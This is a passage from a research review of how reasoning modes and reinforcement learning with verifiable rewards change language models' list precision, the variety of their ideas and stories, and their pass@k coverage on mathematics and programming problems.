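Han and colleagues also measured how many of the correct categories in direct answers were kept in reasoned answers. The share was 83.5% on a dataset with detailed emotion labels, and 86.5% and 89.4% on two others. In one clip, a speaker says how hard it is for a divorced woman with a child to find a partner, and the correct labels are "angry" and "dissatisfied". The direct answer included "angry" along with three other emotions. When the model reasoned, it weighed the woman's relaxed posture against her tone of voice and left "angry" out of its final answer.

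The model's probabilities changed in a similar way. For each category, Han and colleagues added up the first-token probabilities of all its emotion words. Reasoning lowered this total for the correct categories, but lowered it by a larger factor for the most likely wrong ones. The model therefore separated right from wrong more clearly, though it was less confident in the right answers. Such a model will list fewer labels and leave out some correct ones.

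It is unclear how much of this comes from reasoning itself. The training rewarded the F1 of reasoned answers, which falls when a model adds wrong labels. The model may therefore have learned to list fewer labels after reasoning, but not when answering directly. Han and colleagues try to remove the trade-off with their own training method, which rewards recall and precision separately.

The datasets also affect the result. Four of the five give each clip a single label, chosen by majority vote among annotators. A direct answer that lists four emotions is more likely to include that label, but the other three lower its precision even if some annotators chose them. This scoring would favour longer lists on recall and shorter lists on precision with any model.

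### Rare features in a set of documents

*The Rarity Blind Spot* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2025) gave models sets of 10, 20 or 40 documents, either résumés or news summaries, and asked which features of each document were rare across the set. A feature counted as rare if it appeared in no more than a fixed share of the documents, such as 10% or 20%. The researchers generated the features and controlled how often each one appeared, so they had a complete list of correct answers.

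| Model | Documents | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Résumés | 20.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | News summaries | 22.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | Résumés | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | News summaries | 18.7 | 36.3 |

Without thinking, Gemini listed many common features as rare. Its recall was relatively high, but its precision was below 30%. Maekawa and colleagues describe the thinking version as more selective but do not report how many features each version listed, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The thinking version must still have listed most of the correct features on average, because its average F1 of 77.8 requires an average recall of at least 64%.

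Models were still prompted to reason when thinking was switched off, because the prompt told every model to explain its reasoning before listing the features, and the answer format had a field for it. With thinking off, Gemini wrote more tokens than most of the other models tested. The experiment therefore compared a thinking mode with a kind of chain-of-thought prompt, and the thinking mode did far better. Similarly, in the brainstorming study, a chain-of-thought prompt did not raise originality the way Haase and colleagues say reasoning models do.

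The gain may come more from better counting than from a general preference for short lists. A model has to count the documents that contain a feature to determine that it is rare, and a model that counts correctly will leave out common features. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested counting directly by asking two models how many records in a long text belonged to a given category. Thinking raised accuracy from 32% to 96% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 62% for a Gemma model.

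Thinking did not fully solve the problem. In the hardest setting, with 40 documents and a threshold of 20%, only 22% of the features that Gemini listed with thinking on were correct, and 76% were too common. Maekawa and colleagues then had the model compare each listed feature with all the documents, one at a time, and discard those it judged to be common. This raised precision to about 70% and F1 by a relative 65%, but slightly lowered recall. The second step could only delete features, so it is a direct example of filtering.

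### Facts, code defects and diagnoses

Questions with several factual answers test whether thinking can also help a model find items. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by one singer that received a certain nomination. Thinking raised F1 for every model they ran both with and without it. The gain was larger for simple lists than for lists that also required details about each item.

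F1 alone does not show whether the lists became longer or shorter. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the models the Wikipedia page containing the answer, F1 rose by 34 to 65 points, far more than it did with thinking. This suggests that the models were mostly failing to recall facts, and checking a list cannot add facts that are missing from it.

Thinking seems to help with this kind of recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored but cannot produce directly from facts it has not stored. In models built for thinking, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the first group and a much smaller share of the second. Between 10% and 20% of facts were accessible only with thinking. Each question covered a single fact, so the results do not measure list length, but they suggest why a list produced with thinking could contain more correct items.

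*SBVUL* (2026) asked models to identify the individual statements that make a piece of code vulnerable to attack. When the reasoning effort of Qwen 3.8 was raised from none to medium, precision rose from 0.212 to 0.261 and recall stayed almost the same (0.455 and 0.450). Without reasoning, the model correctly identified 173 vulnerable statements. If the precision and recall figures cover all the vulnerable functions together, it must have flagged about 816 statements without reasoning and 655 with it, a reduction of about 20%.

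The results improved, but the time per function rose from 103 to 399 seconds. The 26 timeouts at medium effort may have shortened some of the lists. Most of the flagged statements were still wrong.

A model's list of diagnoses can be short but still too long compared with the hospital's records. In *EarlyDx* (2026), models without special training listed between 1.76 and 6.0 diagnoses per emergency visit, while the records listed about 1.4. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall (0.83) but one of the lowest precision scores (0.17). A model trained further for the task listed about 1.2 diagnoses and had the best precision and F1, so training can shorten lists independently of the thinking setting.

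An experienced clinician working from the same records listed an average of 2.6 diagnoses, with a precision of only 0.20. The hospital's list contains the diagnoses coded for billing and omits those that doctors considered and later ruled out. A doctor deciding which tests to order might want the longer list.

### Better precision, different list lengths

In every experiment with separate precision results, precision improves with reasoning, but the effects on list length and recall vary between experiments.

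| Task | Model | List length with reasoning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling Bee | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Shorter | Higher | Higher |
| Spelling Bee | Five Qwen3 models | Longer | Higher | Higher |
| Emotion labels | Han and colleagues' baseline model | Shorter | Higher | Lower |
| Rare features | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not reported | Higher | Unclear |
| Code defects | Qwen 3.8 | Shorter (estimate) | Higher | About the same |

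Much of the disagreement could come from the lists the models produce without reasoning. In the Spelling Bee, more than half of Claude's words were wrong, so there was a lot to remove. The Qwen3 models listed at most ten words when 47 were possible, and most of the words they listed were wrong. Deleting those could improve their lists only slightly, while finding new words could improve them far more. In emotion labelling, most clips had one correct label and the direct answers already contained several, so there was little to find and plenty to remove. No study has tested this explanation by varying the starting list while keeping the model and task the same.

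If this is correct, reasoning would shorten lists that contain many errors and lengthen lists that miss many answers. Which happens more often would depend on the model's default behavior.

These results may not apply to brainstorming. Most of the items that reasoning removed in these tasks were wrong, because the word did not exist or the feature was not rare. Using a plastic bottle as a vase is an ordinary but valid idea. A model that leaves it out must be judging how interesting the idea is, which none of these experiments tested.

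## Whether thinking makes repeated ideas and stories more alike

Testing whether a model repeats its ideas requires running it more than once. Repetition matters when many people ask one model the same question, or when a program asks it for hundreds of research ideas and keeps the best. If thinking leads a model to the same few ideas every time, extra runs add little, however good each idea is.

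In one 2026 study, research ideas on the same topic differed more when models reasoned more, but in another from the same year, turning thinking on made models propose the same kind of idea more often. These findings seem to conflict, but the researchers measured variety in different ways, and the two measures can give different results for the same set of ideas.

### Embedding distance and category entropy

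For N ideas, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, calculate the average embedding distance as

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the embedding of idea i, scaled to length one, and the sum covers every pair once. The product zᵢ · zⱼ is the cosine similarity of ideas i and j. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, so their distance is 0.

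Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give examples from a task about fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, although they meant nearly the same thing. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

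Category entropy depends less on wording, because researchers first sort the ideas into categories. If P(c) is the share of ideas in category c and there are K categories, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1 / log₂ K) × Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

The entropy is 1 when the ideas spread evenly over all the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. If there are seven categories, and half the ideas fall into one while the rest spread evenly over the other six, the entropy is 0.82. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores differences between ideas in the same category.

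### More reasoning effort

The evidence for greater variety comes from *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The researchers generated over 300,000 ideas for scientific keywords with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They compared ideas that shared a keyword.

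Raising reasoning effort from low to high made the ideas more varied, increasing the average embedding distance between them by 13–36%. Language models also rated the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity, and these scores did not detectably differ between low and high effort.

The researchers used three embedding models and had two other models compare ideas in pairs. The findings were consistent across all of these, so a quirk of one embedding model is unlikely to explain them. The researchers leave open whether the added variety is scientifically meaningful.

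### Turning thinking on

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each one, they identified a few earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave models these earlier papers' titles and abstracts and asked for one new research idea.

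GPT-5.4-mini then sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed, with seven categories for each. The gap might be a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, or two lines of research that nobody had connected. Two of the researchers checked the labels for 150 papers and mostly agreed with them, but they could see the labels while judging, which tends to raise agreement.

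12% of the published papers set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47–64% of the ideas from the nine main models. Thinking raised the share in both models that Chen and colleagues tested with and without it.

| Measure | Published papers | Qwen3-8B, off → on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: unconnected lines of research | 12.1% | 49.7% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 59.1% |
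| Method: combining existing approaches | 5.1% | 38.7% → 52.2% | 22.5% → 30.7% |
| Entropy of gaps | 0.926 | 0.658 → 0.481 | 0.683 → 0.620 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.734 → 0.649 | 0.845 → 0.823 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's ideas were slightly better individually but more uniform as a set. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 11.0% of them as superficial combinations of earlier work, down from 20.6% without thinking, and rated them slightly less generic. DeepSeek's quality ratings barely changed.

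The entropy of gaps fell in both halves of the collection, but the entropy of methods fell only for machine learning. For the *Nature Communications* papers, it rose slightly in both models, from 0.635 to 0.657 for Qwen and from 0.652 to 0.680 for DeepSeek. Yet methods that combine existing approaches became more common there too, rising from 16% to 33% of Qwen's ideas. These methods started as a minority, so their growth probably made the overall distribution more even, which can raise entropy even as one template spreads.

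The task itself may encourage models to connect papers, since the prompt presents several at once and asks for gaps and opportunities. With thinking off, Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral prompt, which lowered the share of ideas about unconnected research from 50% to 45% for Qwen but raised it from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek. Both changes are smaller than the effect of thinking. On a sample of 1,000 papers, they also replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full texts, which raised Qwen's share from 46% to 55%. More source material can therefore push a model towards the same template even when thinking is off.

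Token limits make the result less certain. The researchers capped the models they ran themselves at 2,048 new tokens and dropped every paper for which any model failed to give a valid answer. If the cap included reasoning text, the comparison leaves out the cases where the model reasoned longest.

### One template, many topics

Both results could be correct, because ideas can move apart in topic and wording while following one template. Suppose a model produces two sets of four ideas about batteries:

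| Set | Idea | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measure how much capacity car batteries lose in cold weather | Missing evidence |
| A | Explain why car batteries lose capacity in cold weather | Missing explanation |
| A | Find out whether laboratory results on cold car batteries hold on real roads | Narrow scope |
| A | Make cold-weather tests of car batteries cheaper | Limited resources |
| B | Combine battery chemistry with research on hibernating frogs | Unconnected research |
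| B | Combine battery recycling with auction theory | Unconnected research |
| B | Combine battery fire safety with studies of crowd movement | Unconnected research |
| B | Combine battery design with the geometry of origami | Unconnected research |

The ideas in set A share a subject and many of their words, so their embeddings would probably be close together. They fall evenly into four of the seven categories, which gives an entropy of 0.71. The ideas in set B cover frogs, auctions, crowds and origami, so their embeddings would probably be farther apart, but they all fall into one category, which gives an entropy of 0. Set B would be better for finding unfamiliar topics, and set A for finding different ways to contribute to one topic.

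Real model output is somewhat like this. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence without its field-specific details. The main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced without thinking, compared with 2% of the published ideas. Thinking made this template even more common.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

The battery example shows that the two measures can disagree, but the studies may conflict for other reasons. Wang and colleagues provide a useful check because they switched reasoning on and off, as Chen and colleagues did, but measured embedding distance.

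The experiment used four open models from 2026 and 15 machine learning topics. For each topic, each model wrote 50 ideas from the topic alone. It also wrote 50 ideas for each of five methods of choosing papers for it to read. Each method supplied ten sets of eight papers, and the model wrote five ideas per set. In total, the models wrote 18,000 ideas with reasoning and 18,000 without.

With reasoning on, the average distance among the 50 ideas fell from 0.424 to 0.413, and the average quality score rose from 5.71 to 6.04 out of 10. Quality rose and variety fell for the Qwen, GLM and Nemotron models, while both rose for Gemma.

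Embedding distance can also fall when reasoning is switched on, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole conflict. It may still explain part of it, since embedding distance fell by less than 3% while Qwen3-8B's entropy of gaps fell by 27%, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

Another possible explanation is that the effort study compared ideas on the same keyword, while Chen and colleagues compared single ideas across thousands of different sets of papers. Thinking might vary the answers to one prompt while making answers to different prompts more alike. The results from Wang and colleagues count against this. They report that the gap between the distance among all 50 ideas and the distance among ideas from the same papers grew from 0.077 to 0.090 with reasoning. Together with the overall averages, this implies that repeated ideas from one prompt also became more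 alike, with the distance among them falling roughly 6%, from about 0.36 to 0.34.

The sampling settings could partly explain this fall. The runs with reasoning used a top-p of 0.95, while the runs without it used each model's default. If the defaults kept more of the unlikely tokens, the reasoning runs would have been somewhat less varied even if reasoning itself had no effect.

The quality gain also warrants some caution. Clarity improved the most (0.63 points) and feasibility the least (0.15 points), so part of the gain comes from explaining ideas better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores, which correlated at only 0.31 with the average ratings of three PhD students on a sample of 20 ideas.

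With reasoning, the ideas became more novel compared with the papers a model had read, rising from 3.16 to 3.37 out of 5, but slightly less novel compared with related work found through a web search, falling from 2.29 to 2.21. Only Qwen improved on the web comparison. That comparison covered just two topics, but it suggests that ideas less like the supplied papers are not necessarily new.

#### Effort levels and models

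Turning reasoning on may affect variety differently from raising the effort level. Starting to reason could draw a model towards an obvious plan, while reasoning for longer could let it consider and reject that plan. Variety would then fall between "off" and "low" and rise between "low" and "high". None of these studies ran the same models on the same prompts at every level, including "off", which would be necessary to test this.

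Low effort may sometimes have been close to no reasoning. In the effort study, low-effort runs with a prompt designed for variety used 80–100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea than high-effort runs with the ordinary prompt. If low-effort runs with the ordinary prompt also used little reasoning, comparing low with high effort would be much like comparing reasoning off with reasoning on for at least some models, and the conflict would remain.

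The choice of models is harder to rule out. The effort study used three leading commercial models, while both on/off studies used open models, with none in common. Gemma's result shows that switching reasoning on can also increase variety. In Chen and colleagues' study, the entropy of gaps fell almost three times as much for Qwen3-8B as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger of the two. If this narrowing keeps weakening as models improve, it could disappear or reverse in the leading ones, but two models are far too few to establish such a trend.

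### First ideas in separate sessions

Comparisons of deployed models, such as the marketing study by Bhat and colleagues, show no consistent link between reasoning and variety. In that study, OpenAI's o3 gave varied answers when asked for consumer insights but only moderately varied ones when asked for ideas.

Deng and colleagues ran 99 sessions per model, asking for ten fitness products in each. They sorted every idea by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product, using 28 categories in total. To measure how differently the sessions began, they repeatedly drew ten sessions and counted how many categories their first ideas covered. The table also shows how many combinations of the three labels appeared among all the ideas.

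| Source | Categories in ten first ideas | Combinations in all ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 208 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 68 |

Ten first ideas must cover at least three categories, one for each label, so GPT-5.6 Sol opened most sessions with nearly the same kind of product. Of the three models, only GPT-4o lacks reasoning training. Both reasoning models covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o, but Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. The models also differ in size, age and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

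A chain-of-thought prompt that also asked for different ideas more than doubled the number of combinations for both reasoning models, but lowered Gemini's count for first ideas from 9.1 to 7.1. Planning a varied list within each session does not guarantee that separate sessions will start with different ideas.

### Stories

For fiction, variety in plot matters more than variety in wording. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum and had ten models write two stories for each. They also collected stories that people had posted for the same prompts. A judge read a reference story and two others on the same prompt, and chose which of the two had a narrative more like the reference's.

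Self-similarity is how often the judge chose a story from the same source as the reference. In the main comparison, it was 31% for people and between 80% and 90% for most of the larger models. So two stories by the same model usually resembled each other more than either resembled a story from another source, which was not usually true of stories by two people.

In a smaller comparison, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that Qwen3's self-similarity was 83.5% with thinking off and 89.8% with it on, which suggests that thinking made its stories more alike.

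The result for OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is unclear. Thennal D K and Hatzel write that the thinking version has a lower self-similarity "at 93.5 vs 89.8", but 93.5 is the higher number. If they list the thinking version first, as they do for Qwen3, its stories were more alike and both model families moved in the same direction. If "lower" is correct, the families moved in opposite directions. Their conclusion that thinking has at most a mild effect, specific to the model family, fits the second reading better but does not confirm it. The OLMo comparison is also between two separately trained models, so training could explain a difference in either direction.

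Even the Qwen3 result is weak evidence, because it is based on only two stories per prompt in each mode and the judge was a small model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. Self-similarity also depends on the competing stories, so it can rise without Qwen3's stories becoming more alike. If thinking gave Qwen3 a more distinctive kind of plot, the judge would match its stories to each other more easily even if they varied as much as before.

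Reasoning may have a limited effect on stories because models use it differently when they write. *R2-Write* (2026) compares the reasoning texts of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on mathematics and writing tasks. On the writing tasks, the models mostly divided the work into smaller goals and rarely checked or reversed a decision. A model that plans a story but never checks the plan could easily settle on the same familiar plot each time. Turning the reasoning off may not help either. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it in Olmo 3 models trained to think, the variety of the models' answers did not recover.

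## Repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, researchers can use pass@k to test whether the variety in a model's repeated attempts is useful. They plot it against the number of attempts, from one to hundreds or thousands.

If RLVR training led to "fewer but better" outputs, the trained model would solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many.

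### Reading a pass@k curve

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the two problems gives these scores:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model on one attempt, but its success rate never exceeds 50%, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts.

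In a real experiment, it is hard to tell whether a model never solves a problem or solves it only rarely. If the trained model solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@64 would be only 53%, but its pass@4096 would be 99%. A lower score at the right end of a curve therefore shows that some solutions have become rare, but it doesn't show that the model has lost them completely.

Researchers estimate each point with the unbiased formula introduced earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where c of the n attempts are correct. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Averaging over every possible pick gives a steadier estimate than running a single batch of k attempts. This advantage disappears when k equals n, because there is only one possible pick, and the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Yue and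 colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the right-hand end, which matters most for their argument, can depend on single successes.

### Base models catch up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the experiments that started the debate about RLVR and breadth. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US competition for strong high-school students. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and image-based mathematics, using starting models already trained to follow instructions.

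The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

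To study the effect of training more closely, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on problems from the Omni-MATH collection, using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. They then tested the model on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
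| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps added only about 3 points of accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In total, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 test problems.

These results do not fully support the paper's statement that base models consistently do better when given many attempts. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, three produced models that scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, and all six did so on MATH500. The differences are only a few problems, so after a short training run the trained and base models are best described as about equal.

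Part of the early gain may also come from formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. A base model that can solve a problem but often formats the answer badly would have a low pass@1 and a much higher pass@256.

Reduced randomness explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

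The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and adds no new reasoning. As evidence, they show that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

The narrowing also did not appear in every kind of reasoning model. A 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning texts stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. Imitation gives a model solutions it might never have produced itself, whereas RLVR can only reward the model's own attempts.

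### Problems kept, gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. If a model solves ten new problems after training but no longer solves ten others, its pass@k stays the same. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separated gains from losses by comparing models before and after RLVR question by question. A question counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the check. Most models made thousands of attempts per question, but OLMo 2 made 256.

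| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
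| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained, but most could still solve at least 93% of the questions they could solve before.

Some of the changes are sampling noise. If a model solves a question once in every n attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all n attempts in a given run, so two runs of the same model would give different results on some of the hardest questions. Noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance between them is more informative than either count. The imbalance could be chance for Phi-4, OLMo 2 and the vision model. It is probably not chance for the other five, and it is far too large to be chance for the two ProRL models.

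The gains in reliability are much larger than the losses in coverage. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, up from 12% before training. Both versions reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, first-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but the share of questions solved with 1,024 attempts fell from 40% to 30%.

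A further experiment, by Wu and colleagues, suggests that these losses come from RLVR and not from further training in general. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher than the SFT model with one attempt (41% versus 36%) but much lower with 256 (55% versus 67%). The original model scored 63% with 256 attempts, so SFT had increased its coverage and DAPO had reduced it. Across all six benchmarks, SFT never reduced total coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on two.

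### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once. Models do not guess uniformly, but a base model that produces many different wrong answers could still score well by luck when it is allowed many attempts.

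Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains the crossing curves. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It uses the pass@k formula, with c as the number of these successes.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. They used an 8B reasoning model to judge each solution several times, because checking thousands by hand would take too long. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before, but with CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised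 its answers.

The gains were less apparent on two of the five benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and absent on a third, Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers differ too much from DAPO's training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also give a theoretical reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

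advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning and the rest use faulty reasoning. Correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning gives it 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of +1.46 and those with faulty reasoning have −0.36. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more likely.

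This holds on average for questions in the training set whenever correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee improvement on new questions. It also does not prevent the loss of rare correct solutions, and a lucky guess still earns the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained faulty reasoning.

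Lucky guesses probably do inflate base models' scores on AIME, so a crossing there is weak evidence that RLVR has removed any reasoning ability. They don't explain the crossing in programming well, because a solution must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also checked some solutions by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case for the base model.

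The judge can also approve a faulty solution, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. It may reject short solutions that skip steps, which could penalise the base model for its writing style. The AIME result held whether Wen and colleagues required one, most or all of the judge's verdicts to be positive. But repeating the judgement does little to correct a consistent bias, and they tested only one pair of fully trained models.

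### Longer and broader training

The ProRL paper suggests another possible objection, that the early experiments stopped too soon and trained on too few kinds of task. ProRL, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", trains a 1.5B model for much longer and on other tasks as well as mathematics. It penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, periodically resets that copy, and makes other changes intended to stop the model's answers from becoming less varied. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL paper reported new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

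ProRL's starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, so it was not strictly a base model. The comparison therefore shows what further reinforcement learning adds to an existing reasoning model.

The counts from Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, only partly support its argument. Version 2 gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. Version 1 kept an advantage at every number of attempts shown on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices. Real expansion is therefore possible and seems more likely on tasks the starting model handled poorly. But version 2 also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so broader training did not prevent losses there.

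Task choice can also affect these counts, because a benchmark that the starting model can almost complete with enough attempts leaves few questions for training to add. Version 2's starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions at least once, leaving 136 unsolved. Outside mathematics, it had 705 unsolved questions.

Longer training with an ordinary recipe seems to make the narrowing worse. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 kept falling between 150 and 450 steps. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO and found that its pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved more problems at some intermediate checkpoints than at the start, but fewer by the end.

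Any benefit of ProRL must therefore come from more than the length of its training, but it is hard to say which part matters. A penalty for moving away from the reference copy is unlikely to be enough, because Yue and colleagues found that a fixed version of such a penalty greatly lowered pass@128. They did not reset the reference copy or train on a broad mixture of tasks. Separating these influences would require training one model on the same tasks for different lengths of time, and on different mixtures of tasks for the same length of time.

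### Problems the starting model had missed

Ordinary RLVR struggles with problems that a model never solves. If all attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts would produce such a group 97% of the time.

In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this by showing the model a few solutions. Their method has three steps:

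1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows how difficult the problem is for that model.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to ten problems that the student rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, and the student imitates them.
3. The student practises with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of this with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. With the same number of attempts, the trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, which implies that they failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Gains outnumbered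 losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains.

Much of this gain could come from the teacher, since the models discussed earlier that imitated solutions gained coverage without any further reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model that saw the teacher's solutions and received no RLVR. Their results show that imitation and reinforcement learning together can increase coverage, but not that reinforcement learning did so alone.

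The starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. A DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 83% within 256 attempts in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Something in the test setup, such as a short limit on answer length, may have stopped the larger model from finishing. If so, it could already solve some of the 538 problems at the start, and part of the improvement came from learning to finish or format an answer.

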